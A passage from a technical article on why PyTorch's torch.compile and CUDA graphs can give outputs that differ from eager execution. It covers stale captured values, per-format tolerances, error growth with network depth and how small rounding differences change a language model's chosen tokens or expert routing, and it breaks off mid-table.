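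A program can also leave a graph with a stale address by replacing an array instead of overwriting it. In another of NVIDIA's examples, the program creates a new learning-rate array at each step, with the values 2, 3, 4 and 5, but the graph keeps reading the old array, which holds 1.

Moving a frozen number to GPU memory can change the rounding. When the exponent is a Python number equal to 3, PyTorch's power function computes x × x × x. When the exponent is in a GPU array, it calls a general power routine. For x = 1 + 2⁻¹² in fp32, the two multiplications give 1 + 3 × 2⁻¹² + 2⁻²³, which is one ulp below the correctly rounded cube, so a more accurate routine would return a different number. The baseline for the repaired program should therefore be an eager run of the repaired code, not of the original.

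### Branches, loops and conditional nodes

A CUDA graph contains only the branch that Python took during capture. In NVIDIA's example, a function adds its two inputs, both equal to 1, when a counter is even and subtracts them when it is odd. The program captures the function when the counter is 3, so the graph contains the subtraction. When the counter reaches 4, eager execution would return 2, but the replay returns 0.

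Python code that runs after the graph can also go wrong if it relies on a value that Python code in the captured function was supposed to update. One of NVIDIA's programs increases a counter inside the captured function, then uses it afterwards to decide whether to flip a sign. The counter stays at 4 during replay, so the program flips the sign every time. Replay can also skip hooks, which are functions that users attach to parts of a model. When NVIDIA attached hooks to a model and its three layers after capture, only the hook on the whole model ran. If a skipped hook would have modified a layer's output, the result changes.

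One remedy is to compute both branches on the GPU and select the right result there. Another is to replace the branch with arithmetic, as PyTorch did for gradient clipping, which scales gradients down when their overall norm is too large. In PyTorch 1.0, the clipping function used a Python condition to decide whether to scale. By version 1.13, it always multiplied the gradients by a factor capped at 1. Multiplying by exactly 1 changes no bits, so gradients that don't need clipping stay the same.

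But the rewrite also moved the sum of the weight arrays' contributions to the norm from Python, which uses fp64, to the GPU, which usually computes it in fp32. The scaling factor can therefore differ in its last digits. This affects eager and captured runs alike, so the difference would appear when comparing PyTorch versions, but not when comparing eager execution with replay.

CUDA graphs can also contain "conditional nodes", which control what runs during a replay based on a condition evaluated on the GPU. CUDA 12.4 introduced IF nodes, which run part of the graph once if the condition is true, and WHILE nodes, which repeat part of the graph as long as the condition stays true. CUDA 12.8 added an optional else branch to IF nodes, which runs when the condition is false.

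According to NVIDIA's guides, PyTorch 2.9 offers no access to these conditional nodes. Since version 2.12, released in May 2026, PyTorch can capture `torch.cond`, its function for two-way branches, as IF nodes. At release this worked in eager mode and with the `cudagraphs` backend, while Inductor support was still planned. Version 2.14 added support for `torch.while_loop` in September (PyTorch, 2026). The GPU checks the condition before the loop and after each pass, so the same graph can run a different number of passes on each replay. The loop must have a fixed maximum number of passes and can carry only arrays from one pass to the next.

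These functions help only if the programmer uses them, because an ordinary Python `if` or `while` inside a hand-written capture still follows the path it took when PyTorch recorded the graph.

### Overwritten, freed and missing data

A CUDA graph writes its result to the same array on every replay, whereas eager execution normally creates a new array for each result. One of NVIDIA's programs replays a graph that computes x² + 1 for x = 0, 1 and 2 and keeps the three outputs in a list. The outputs should be 1, 2 and 5, which add up to 8. Since all three entries refer to the same array, they all contain 5 after the last replay and add up to 15. Copying each output before the next replay gives the right answer.

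Several graphs can also share a memory pool, which saves memory, but replaying them in the wrong order can corrupt their results. In one example, an intermediate value of the first graph has the same address as the output of the second. The program replays the second graph, which correctly writes 4, and then the first, which overwrites it with 3. In a similar example, three functions should have gradients of 4, 6 and 8, but the program gets 6, 3 and 8 because it replays their forward and backward passes in a different order from the one in which it captured them. Pipeline parallelism, which splits a model between GPUs and works on several small batches at once, produces this kind of interleaving.

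Wrong results like these are plausible numbers of the right size. Reading freed memory often produces an obviously wrong value. For example, one of NVIDIA's graphs returns 94,457,301,632,419 instead of 3 when it copies a number from CPU memory that the program has already freed. Errors from freed GPU memory are harder to notice, because PyTorch may have reused the memory for another array with ordinary values.

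A CUDA graph can also omit some of a program's work, because capture records only operations submitted to the capturing stream or to streams properly linked to it. In NVIDIA's example, a program adds 1 to a number and then calls a library that doubles the sum on the default stream. The graph contains only the addition, so replay never doubles the sum and, for an input of 4, returns 0 instead of 10.

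This may explain a report on PyTorch's forum, *The CUDA kernel produces different results when running in CUDA Graph mode*. The user's kernel uses the largest absolute value in each row to set the scale for converting that row to 4-bit integers. The posted code launches the kernel without naming a stream, so it goes to the default stream. If that kept the kernel out of the graph, a replay would not recalculate the scale for new input. Nobody in the thread confirmed this explanation.

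NVIDIA's example of a race between the CPU and the GPU produces wrong results in eager execution too. The program writes 0, 1, 2 and 3 in turn to pinned memory, which is CPU memory that the GPU can copy from while the CPU keeps running. It has the GPU square each number but doesn't wait for the copy to finish before writing the next one.

| Number | Correct square | Eager | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
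| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Comparing the last two columns would reveal a problem only in the first row, although the eager results for 1 and 2 are also wrong. Replays make such races more likely because the CPU is free as soon as it has launched the graph.

### What torch.compile guards against

When a programmer captures a graph by hand, PyTorch manages the capturing stream and the private memory pool but checks little else, so the programmer has to avoid most of these problems. The "reduce-overhead" mode of torch.compile handles several of them automatically.

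| Situation | Capture by hand | "reduce-overhead" mode |
|---|---|---|
| The program passes a new input array | Replay reads the old array | PyTorch copies the new data to the recorded address |
| The input has a new shape | Replay processes the old shape | PyTorch records another graph |
| The code contains a Python branch | Replay follows the recorded path | PyTorch leaves the branch outside the CUDA graph |
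| A kernel uses a CPU number that may change | Replay uses the old number | PyTorch does not use a CUDA graph for the affected code |
| The program reads an output after a later replay | It gets the later result | PyTorch raises an error |

These precautions slow execution. Ghosh and colleagues found that copying inputs took up to 24 per cent of a CUDA graph's execution time. A single number stored on the CPU can also prevent PyTorch from capturing many kernels around it. In a speech-recognition model, the attention code divides its scores by such a number. PyTorch has no guarantee that the number will stay constant, so it doesn't use a CUDA graph there. After a small edit that made the code suitable for capture, the model ran 2.28 times as fast with CUDA graphs.

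torch.compile can't repair a race in the user's own code, and a custom operator that launches its kernel on the wrong stream remains the programmer's responsibility.

### Separating CUDA graphs from fusion

Inductor's "reduce-overhead" mode combines generated kernels with CUDA graphs, so a mismatch with eager execution could come from either. torch.compile's `cudagraphs` backend separates the two by running PyTorch's original kernels in CUDA graphs, after capturing and processing the model as `aot_eager` does. A test helper in PyTorch compiles a function either with this backend or in "reduce-overhead" mode, so developers can test CUDA graphs with and without Inductor's kernels.

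| Run | Kernels | CUDA graphs |
|---|---|---|
| `aot_eager` backend | Original | No |
| `cudagraphs` backend | Original | Yes |
| Inductor, default mode | Mostly generated | No |
| Inductor, "reduce-overhead" mode | Mostly generated | Yes |

If outputs differ between the two runs with original kernels, or between the two Inductor runs, CUDA graphs are the likely cause. If they differ between `aot_eager` and Inductor's default mode, the cause is in Inductor. Plain eager execution is a slightly worse baseline for the `cudagraphs` backend than `aot_eager`, because the earlier steps of compilation can also change where a rounding happens, as they did in the matrix product with an fp32 result.

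NVIDIA's *Debugging Strategies* recommends turning on deterministic algorithms, fixing the random seed and comparing eager outputs with replayed ones. If they differ, the programmer captures smaller and smaller parts of the model until only the faulty operation is left. NVIDIA's sample code accepts a relative difference of 0.0001 plus an absolute difference of 0.00001.

That tolerance is too loose for this test. If the shapes are the same and the kernels are deterministic, replay should match bit for bit, and a tolerance can hide a frozen value. For a weight near 0.1, the sample code allows a difference of 0.00002. An Adam update is often about as large as the learning rate. If the learning rate falls from 0.001 to 0.00099 and the graph keeps using the old value, the weight is off by only about 0.00001 after one step, so the test passes.

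The test also needs at least two replays, with values that change between them. In the exponent example, the first replay correctly returns 8, and the error appears only when the exponent should have become 4.

A user training a very large model tried a version of this test and described it in the forum thread *NaNs with torch.compile (inductor, mode="reduce-overhead"), OOM with backend="cudagraphs"*. The user trained the model in fp16 mixed precision with PyTorch 2.4.0 on more than 40 machines.

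| Run | Result |
|---|---|
| Eager | No NaNs |
| Inductor, default mode | No NaNs |
| Inductor, "reduce-overhead" mode | NaNs after some training steps |
| `cudagraphs` backend | No NaNs, but ran out of GPU memory |

Fusion probably did not cause the NaNs, although the user suspected it and chose the `cudagraphs` backend to avoid it. Inductor's default mode also fuses operations, and it produced no NaNs. The two Inductor runs differ mainly in their use of CUDA graphs, so a stale value or overwritten memory is a better guess than rounding.

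The `cudagraphs` run is inconclusive because it may have ended too early to show the NaNs, which appeared in "reduce-overhead" mode only after some training. PyTorch reported 12.89 GiB in private pools, such as those for CUDA graphs, on a GPU with about 44.5 GiB of memory.

The NaNs also disappeared when the user added print statements to find them. A print statement usually causes a graph break, which changes both what goes into each CUDA graph and which operations Inductor can fuse, so either CUDA graphs or fusion could have caused the NaNs. The user couldn't reproduce the problem on a single machine, and the thread doesn't establish a cause. With a smaller batch, a run using the `cudagraphs` backend might have stayed within memory long enough to show whether CUDA graphs alone produce the NaNs.

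## Measured differences between eager and compiled outputs

Compiling a small fp32 program with PyTorch usually changes its outputs by less than 0.0001. Differences in bf16 can be thousands of times larger, but few people have measured them on whole language models. These figures depend on how the difference is measured.

### Absolute error, relative error, ulps and cosine similarity

The maximum absolute error is the largest gap between a compiled element and its eager counterpart. Relative error divides each gap by the size of the eager value. Error in ulps divides it by the ulp at that size. Two elements of an fp32 output show how far these measures can disagree:

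| Eager | Compiled | Absolute error | Relative error | Error in ulps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 + 2⁻²¹ | 2⁻²¹, about 0.0000005 | 0.000012 per cent | 1 |
| 2⁻²⁰, about 0.000001 | 1.5 × 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻²¹, about 0.0000005 | 50 per cent | 4,194,304 |

The arithmetic behind the second element may be just as good, even though its relative error is far larger. A value this close to zero often results from terms near 4 almost cancelling, and a one-ulp difference in one of those terms is enough to change the result by half. If the eager value is exactly 0, the relative error is undefined. Wen and colleagues report the maximum absolute error for this reason.

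Absolute error has the opposite weakness. A difference of 0.001 is negligible in an output of 1,000 and enormous in an output of 0.001. Many tests therefore combine the two and accept an element if

|compiled − eager| ≤ absolute tolerance + relative tolerance × |eager|

Cosine similarity treats the eager and compiled outputs as vectors and divides their dot product by the product of their lengths. A result of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. This measure can hide an isolated error. If an eager output consists of 10,000 ones and the compiled output has a 2 in place of one of them, the cosine similarity is still 0.99995. It also ignores scale, so doubling every compiled element would not change the result.

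For language models, people usually compare logits. Modular's *Logit comparison* recommends the mean absolute error, the cosine distance and the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Raw logit differences can mislead because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A large common offset also makes relative errors look small. In two small Pythia language models, *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (Tarawneh, 2026) found that errors relative to the whole logit vector were three to six times smaller than errors relative to that vector with its mean subtracted.

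### Direct comparisons in fp32 and fp64

Wen and colleagues compiled five small fp32 programs on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, using PyTorch 2.3.1, CUDA 12.1 and Triton 2.3.1. They ran inference only, gave the eager and compiled versions identical inputs, and left TF32 off for matrix products.

| Program | Speedup | Maximum absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of elementwise functions | 8.21 | 4.77 × 10⁻⁷ |
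| Two-layer network with a residual connection | 1.01 | 1.67 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two convolutions with batch normalisation | 1.12 | 5.48 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Layer normalisation, elementwise operations and a residual connection | 4.43 | 1.43 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attention | 1.00 | 2.38 × 10⁻⁷ |

The amount of fusion does not predict the size of the difference. Fusion sped up the elementwise chain the most, but the chain's output changed by only 2⁻²¹, which is one ulp for a value between 4 and 8. The two-layer network barely sped up, yet its output changed more than three times as much.

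The eager and compiled outputs differ about 33 times as much for the convolutions as for the next program. TF32 may be the reason, since PyTorch leaves it on for convolutions by default and the A6000 supports it. Suppose the first convolution gives 4,096 in one version and the next fp32 number down, about 4,095.9998, in the other. A second convolution that keeps only the first 11 significant bits would use 4,096 and 4,094, turning a one-ulp difference into a 0.05 per cent difference. Repeating the test with TF32 off would show whether TF32 is the cause.

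In *Torch-DPhys*, Almukhametov and Liu (2026) compared eager and compiled execution in fp64 on a CPU. Their program simulates heat and fluid flow in nuclear reactors and is not a neural network, but it uses PyTorch operations and torch.compile. Their benchmarks ran on an Intel Core Ultra 7 265K with PyTorch 2.13.0.

| Quantity | Largest difference, relative to the quantity's scale |
|---|---|
| Individual compiled kernels | 8.35 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
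| Solutions of linear systems | None |
| Gradient over 10 time steps | 1.40 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Gradient over 40 time steps | 1.14 × 10⁻¹³ |

The kernel difference is about four times the gap between fp64 numbers just above 1. The difference in the 40-step gradient is about 137 times as large as the kernel difference, because each step starts from the slightly different results of the previous one. Factors other than the number of steps also matter. When Almukhametov and Liu moved the simulation from the CPU to a GPU, which also changed the sparse linear solver, the 10-step gradient changed five times as much as the 40-step one. The 10-step run included a rejected step that the solver had to retry.

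Repeated runs on the CPU gave bitwise identical results, so compilation, not nondeterminism, caused these differences. The differences had no effect on the course of the simulation. The solver sets each time step according to how quickly the previous one converged, and the eager and compiled versions both took 200 steps and 266 solver iterations.

For ordinary neural networks, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, measured three image classifiers on 100 test images each. They used an Intel Xeon E5-2650 v4 CPU and an NVIDIA RTX 6000 GPU, and reported the logarithm of the largest deviation:

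| Model and dataset | torch.compile, CPU | torch.compile, GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | −8.42 | −7.74 |
| VGG, CIFAR-100 | −9.65 | −10.31 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | −6.42 | −8.63 |

Their formula doesn't give the base of the logarithm, though they treat the values as powers of ten in the text. If the base is ten, the VGG outputs on the GPU differed by at most 5 × 10⁻¹¹. That would be surprising in fp32, PyTorch's default format, because two different fp32 numbers can be that close only if they are smaller than about 0.0005. If the logarithms are natural, the deviations are between 0.00003 and 0.0016, which is more plausible for whole networks.

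The rankings hold for either base. Neither the CPU nor the GPU consistently gave smaller deviations. On the CPU, torch.compile deviated more than the compilers TVM and ONNX Runtime for all three models. On the GPU, ONNX Runtime deviated most.

### bf16 language models

Very few published studies measure how much a bf16 language model's outputs change when torch.compile or CUDA graphs are turned on or off and everything else is held fixed.

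Some experiments come close to measuring how much a whole network's outputs change. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) compares text generation with and without CUDA graphs, keeping everything else the same, in Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. It was designed to measure speed, and CUDA graphs made each step 1.26 times as fast on an H100. The same setup could be used to compare outputs, which should be identical if the kernels are deterministic. *Inconsistent Results with torch.compile on Identical Environments and GPUs*, a forum report on a compiled bf16 image generator, does not include the size of the differences. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts changed predictions but does not measure changes in the numbers behind them. The fused RMSNorm comparison described earlier measures bf16 differences directly, but only for a single layer.

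The most informative substitute is in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026). Wu and Xu ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 short questions and recorded all 152,064 logits for the first token of each answer. For each question they took the largest logit difference between two versions of the program, then averaged these over the questions. One comparison changed only the attention code, from separate operations to PyTorch's built-in fused attention. The unfused version rounds the attention scores and the softmax to the working format, and the fused version doesn't. Avoiding this rounding is the main effect of operator fusion, so the comparison is relevant even though it did not involve torch.compile.

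| What changed | Average largest logit difference |
|---|---|
| Unfused to fused attention, in fp32 | 0.00006 |
| fp32 to fp16 | 0.033 |
| fp32 to bf16 | 0.26 |
| Batch of 1 to batch of 50, in bf16 | 0.28 |
| Hugging Face to vLLM, in bf16 | 0.28 |
| Unfused to fused attention, in bf16 | 2.08 |

The same change to the attention code had about 34,000 times as much effect in bf16 as in fp32. A bf16 rounding error is up to 65,536 times as large as an fp32 one, so bf16's lower precision explains most of this gap. The difference between fp16 and bf16 is also consistent with their precision, since bf16 rounding errors are eight times as large as fp16 ones and bf16 moved the logits eight times as far from fp32.

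Fusing attention made this model's bf16 logits more accurate. They differed from the fp32 logits by 0.26 on average, compared with 2.07 without fusion. The largest error without fusion was 14.35.

Changing the batch size or the serving program moved the bf16 logits about as far as switching from fp32 to bf16 had. Changing kernels seems to replace one set of bf16 rounding errors with another of similar size. Compiling this model would therefore probably move its logits by a few tenths, and by more if the original code used unfused attention and Inductor fused it. This estimate extrapolates from one model on one unnamed type of GPU, using prompts with a median length of 40 tokens.

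### How errors grow with depth

A difference in one layer gives the next layer a slightly different input, and that layer adds rounding errors of its own. How quickly the total grows depends on what each layer does to the errors it receives. Suppose that each of 64 layers adds a relative error of 2⁻⁸, the most that one bf16 rounding can cause:

| Behaviour of the errors | Relative error after 64 layers |
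|---|---|
| Independent, so they partly cancel | 8 × 2⁻⁸, about 3 per cent |
| All in the same direction | 64 × 2⁻⁸, or 25 per cent |
| All in the same direction, and each layer enlarges earlier errors by 10 per cent | about 1,700 per cent |

*LAMP* (2026), which proposes a way of mixing precisions in language models, notes that standard rounding-error analysis gives bounds that grow exponentially with depth, as in the last row. These are worst-case bounds, and the errors in trained networks are usually much smaller.

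Tarawneh tested this by adding random noise to the weights and activations of networks of different depths, in proportion to the typical magnitude of the values in each array. The amplification G is the change in the output probabilities per unit of noise. Because the noise is independent at each place it enters, G² is a sum with one term for each place. In a plain network every layer contributes about equally, so G grows with the square root of the depth, as the first row of the table shows.

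In a residual network, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, multiplied by some scale s:

new stream = old stream + s × layer(old stream)

Noise inside a layer is also multiplied by s when it enters the stream, so the layer contributes an amount proportional to s². For D layers the theory gives

G² = G₀² + κ × s² × D

where G₀² comes from the first and last parts of the network and κ depends on its design. If s is fixed, G still grows with depth. If s is 1/√D, then s² × D is always 1 and the growth stops. The residual connection by itself is therefore not enough, because its scale has to shrink as the network gets deeper.

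Small fully connected networks behaved roughly as predicted. G grew as depth to the power 0.55 in plain networks and 0.29 in residual networks with a fixed scale. In residual networks with a scale of 1/√D, G fell slightly with depth (exponent −0.06).

Most language models leave s at 1 and instead normalise each layer's copy of the stream before the layer uses it. All layers therefore produce outputs of about the same size, and the stream's size after l layers is roughly proportional to √l. Errors from later layers are a smaller share of the total, with layer l adding only about 1/l to G². Going from 12 to 48 layers raises the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … from 3.1 to 4.5, whereas the corresponding sum for a plain network would quadruple. In an image network of this type, Tarawneh found almost no change in G between 4 and 64 layers.

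G fell with depth in GPT-2, from 7.3 in the 12-layer version to 3.4 in the 48-layer one, but the deeper versions are also wider, so depth alone may not explain this. G was also higher in a 6-layer Pythia model, at about 85, than in a 24-layer one, at 7.5. The 6-layer model's output did not change in proportion to the noise even when the noise was only 0.2 per cent, which is within the range of a single bf16 rounding error.

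These experiments only approximate the effect of compilation. The noise affects the weights too, but eager and compiled programs normally load identical weights. Real rounding errors also depend on the values being rounded, so they are not fully independent of one another.

Normalisation limits growth by controlling the size of each layer's contribution, but it doesn't remove errors already in its input and can enlarge them. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) calculates condition numbers for RMSNorm and layer normalisation. A condition number is the largest factor by which an operation can multiply a relative error, and here the error is measured relative to the largest element. Language models often have a few activations far larger than the rest. For a row with one element of 1,000 and 4,095 others of size 1, half of them negative, the condition number is about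 4.

### Tolerances for each format

Two correct programs can produce almost the same exact value and round it to neighbouring numbers, so a tolerance has to allow at least one ulp. For values just above 1, a tolerance of 0.0001 means something very different in each format:

| Format | Ulps within a tolerance of 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| fp64 | about 450 billion |
| fp32 | about 839 |
| fp16 | 0.1 |
| bf16 | 0.01 |

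This tolerance is reasonable for a short fp32 calculation, but in bf16 it effectively requires bitwise equality. The NVIDIA sample code mentioned earlier adds an absolute tolerance of 0.00001, but a one-ulp difference would still fail for any bf16 value above about 0.002. The fused RMSNorm kernel would therefore fail on the 18.4 per cent of its elements that differed by one ulp, although it was more accurate than the eager version.

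*KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a test of GPU kernels written by language models, raises its tolerance to 0.01 for bf16 to allow for the format's lower precision. This is just above 0.0078, the largest relative gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers. Even so, fewer kernels passed in bf16 than in fp32. A kernel that rounds to bf16 several times can easily differ from the reference by more than one ulp.

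In the forum thread *Numerical Discrepancy Between torch.nn.attention.flex_attention and F.scaled_dot_product_attention*, a PyTorch user compared FlexAttention with PyTorch's built-in attention in a bf16 model with 24 attention layers. In the first layer, 22 of 129,920 elements differed by more than the limit of 0.001, and the largest difference was 0.00341796875. Neighbouring bf16 numbers above 0.25 are at least 0.00195 apart, so two values of that size meet the limit only if they are equal.

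The largest difference, however, was 7 × 2⁻¹¹, which is about seven ulps or more. Since bf16 numbers of 0.125 or more are all multiples of 2⁻¹⁰, at least one of the two values must have been smaller than 0.125, where bf16 numbers are at most 2⁻¹¹ apart. Cancellation in the weighted sum could cause this, so the difference doesn't prove that either kernel is wrong. The model's loss, its average prediction error, differed by 0.06 per cent (6.5201 with FlexAttention and 6.5242 with the built-in version).

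The tolerance for a long sum needs to scale with the size of its terms. When a kernel adds K products in fp32, the rounding error can reach about K × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values. For K = 4,096 that is 0.024 per cent of the sum of absolute values, but errors usually partly cancel, so the total is closer to √K × 2⁻²⁴, or 0.0004 per cent. If the products are large and nearly cancel, the error can exceed the result, and a tolerance based on the result would reject a correct kernel. Rounding the output to bf16 adds an error of up to 0.4 per cent of the result. Kernels that store partial sums in 16 bits can have larger errors, and according to PyTorch, those that use fp16 can return infinity, which no tolerance would cover.

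A tolerance made for bf16 is far too loose for fp32. For an output of 1, a tolerance of 0.01 allows an error of about 84,000 fp32 ulps. It would usually hide an unintended switch to TF32, and it could hide a weight that a CUDA graph had failed to update.

For a whole model, it is more practical to base the tolerance on measured differences, or to compare both outputs with an fp64 run. Wu and Xu take the largest logit difference from fp32 for each prompt and require the 95th percentile of these differences to be at most 0.5. Their three bf16 versions with fused attention passed, at 0.39 to 0.42, and the version with unfused attention failed, at 4.9. When they switched the attention code in fp32, the 95th percentile was only 0.00009, so a limit of 0.5 would accept an fp32 program with a difference more than 5,000 times larger.

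## How a rounding difference changes a prediction or a generated text

A classifier returns the class with the largest logit. A language model using greedy decoding, which has no random sampling, picks the token with the largest logit at each step. Most rounding differences are too small to change which logit is largest, so they have no visible effect. When the two largest logits are close, a rounding difference can change the chosen class or token, and in generated text one changed token can alter everything after it.

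### The gap between the top two logits

Suppose the eager program gives the top two candidates the logits z₁ and z₂, with z₁ > z₂, and compilation changes them by e₁ and e₂. The compiled program prefers the second candidate if z₂ + e₂ > z₁ + e₁, or

e₂ − e₁ > z₁ − z₂

Rounding errors can change which of two logits is larger only if the errors differ by at least the gap between the logits. This cannot happen if each error is smaller than half the gap. With logits of 20.3 and 20, errors smaller than 0.15 in magnitude cannot change the winner. An error of −0.2 in the first and +0.2 in the second would change it, but an error of +0.2 in both would not.

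A candidate ranked third or lower can also be chosen if the error in its logit is large enough, but this is rare. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, a 2026 comparison of number formats, a typical logit moved by about 0.026, while the second and third candidates were usually much more than 0.1 apart. The error built up in the model's hidden layers was about the same whether or not the token changed, but the gap between the top two logits differed by a factor of about 150 between the two cases.

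Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, prove the half-gap rule for text classifiers, along with a version for probabilities. In the probability version, the label stays the same if the absolute changes in all the class probabilities add up to less than the gap between the top two. For example, moving 0.05 from a class at 0.55 to one at 0.45 gives a total change of 0.1, which is just enough for a tie.

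The rule guarantees a stable choice above the threshold, but a smaller gap doesn't guarantee a change. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) ran a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, in fp16 on fixed texts, first one at a time and then in batches of 32:

| Gap between the top two logits | Steps | Changed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1,405 | 62 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1,158 | 0 |
| Above 0.1 | 30,077 | 0 |

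The largest change in a logit was 0.086, so the rule guarantees that a token stays the same only when the gap between the top two logits is above 0.172. But no token changed at a gap above 0.05, because the top two candidates rarely have large errors in opposite directions. Rerunning the texts one at a time changed no tokens, so batching caused all 62 changes.

### Close calls in bf16

Many language models produce logits between 16 and 32, where neighbouring numbers are 0.125 apart in bf16, about 0.016 apart in fp16 and about 0.000002 apart in fp32. If the last layer writes its logits in bf16, rounding can move each one by up to 0.0625 and turn a small gap into a tie. For example, logits of 20.05 and 19.95 both become 20.

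The program then has to break the tie. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) found in *The Silent Hyperparameter* that PyTorch picks the token with the lowest ID, while the serving program LMDeploy picks whichever token its parallel threads happen to return.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, later published as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, give the probabilities at a point where two bf16 answers to the same question split:

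| Next token | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| "know" | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| "have" | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| "need" | 3.18% | 3.39% |

The gap between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the first answer, the logit for "know" is higher than the logit for "have" by ln(49.75/43.91), or 0.125. In the second, the two logits are equal to within the printed precision. The gap between "have" and "need" is about 2.62 both times, or 21 steps of 0.125. These numbers are consistent with "know" having dropped by one bf16 step relative to the others, which left it tied with "have", and the tie-break selected "have".

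*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports how often such small gaps occur. In 2.6 million tokens generated by three models, the median gap ranged from 4 to 19 across the models. About 1 per cent of the gaps were below 0.1, and about one in 10,000 was below 0.001. In this range, the share of steps at risk is proportional to the error, so making the error ten times smaller reduces the number of changed tokens to about a tenth but never eliminates them.

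Moving a bf16 model to a different type of GPU changed the gap by a median of 0.063. When the model computed in fp32 instead, the median change was between 0.00002 and 0.00004.

The effect on classifiers also depends on the number format. Kasa and colleagues trained 180 text classifiers and varied the batch size. In fp32, no label changed in 226,104 comparisons, and probabilities moved by less than 0.00001. In bf16, some labels changed, mostly where the top two classes were close, and one prediction's probabilities moved by 56.7 percentage points. A change in probability can matter even when the label stays the same. For example, if a content filter blocks messages that score at least 0.9, a change from 0.91 to 0.89 lets a message through.

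### From one token to a whole answer

A language model's input includes the tokens it has already generated. Once two programs generate different tokens, they continue from different texts, and their logits then differ by far more than rounding error.

If each token changes independently with probability p, an answer of L tokens stays identical with probability (1 − p)ᴸ. For p = 0.001:

| Length of answer | Probability that it stays identical |
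|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 90 per cent |
| 1,000 tokens | 37 per cent |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.005 per cent |

The measurements by Cooper and colleagues give a rough value of p for a change of GPU. If 1 per cent of gaps are below 0.1, about 0.63 per cent are below the median change of 0.063. Half of those changes widen the gap instead of closing it, so p is about 0.003. At that rate, an answer of 300 tokens would stay identical about 39 per cent of the time.

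Tokens don't change independently, because the gap between the two most likely tokens depends on the text. One token is usually much more likely than the others in the second half of a familiar name, but several may be about equally likely at the start of a sentence. Some answers therefore contain many small gaps and others almost none. Suppose p, the probability that a given token changes, is 0.002 in half of all answers and 0 in the other half. The average is still 0.001, but 57 per cent of 1,000-token answers would stay identical, instead of the 37 per cent expected if p were 0.001 in every answer.

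Repeating a prompt doesn't provide a new trial either. If the eager and compiled programs are both deterministic, their outputs first differ at the same token every time.

Cooper and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the measured share of answers that changed, across 18 combinations of model, benchmark and method. The median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5. Clustered close calls would produce such an overestimate, but the formula is useful as a rough guide for divergences from 0.08 to 100 per cent.

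With random sampling, a token can change even when the top two candidates have very different probabilities. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of that range contains it. If compilation moves the boundary between two tokens' shares from 0.700 to 0.701, the same random number selects a different token about once in 1,000 draws.

### Choosing experts inside the model

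Some models also make discrete choices before computing the logits. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. The half-gap rule applies to the gap between the lowest score among the selected experts and the highest score among the rest.

Suppose a router selects the two experts with the highest scores, and the scores in second and third place are 0.2501 and 0.2500. A rounding difference can swap the order of these two experts and change which one is selected. If they return 2 and −1 for some element, and the selected one has a weight of 0.4, that element of the layer's output changes by 1.2, however small the rounding difference was. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes this amplification as a threat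 to the stability of reinforcement learning.

The router selects experts again in every mixture-of-experts layer. With 48 such layers and a 0.001 chance of a changed selection in each, about 4.7 per cent of tokens would pass through at least one different expert. The next token may still be the same, because the resulting change in the logits must also be large enough to close the gap between the top two.

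The clearest evidence comes from training, where *MoE Pretraining* (2026) changed how a run divides its work among GPUs. The resulting mixture-of-experts model differed from the original about 80 per cent as much as one trained from a new random seed. Most routing decisions were different, but the two models were equally good. This drift occurred at any precision, whereas a model without experts was far more stable and drifted by an amount that depended on the numerical noise. The effect on a compiled model should be smaller, because training feeds each difference back into the weights and generating text with a finished model does not.

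The evidence from text generation is weaker. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran one prompt in five different batches and repeated the test five times. Of the two models without experts, one produced a single text and the other produced two distinct texts. One mixture-of-experts model also produced two, and another averaged 3.8. The models also differed in size and design, and Verma didn't record which experts the mixture-of-experts models used.

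### Experiments on batch size and hardware

The two best-known experiments on changed text, both from 2025, vary batch size or hardware rather than compilation. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and generated 1,000 tokens each time. Batch size varied with server load, and a different batch size can change the order in which numbers are added.

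The model generated 1,000 texts, of which 80 were distinct, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With kernels whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, so changes in batch size had caused the differences.

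Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in vLLM, also with greedy decoding. They used every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32), which makes 12 configurations. The largest spread in accuracy came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes out long calculations before it answers:

| Standard deviation across the 12 configurations | bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
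|---|---|---|---|
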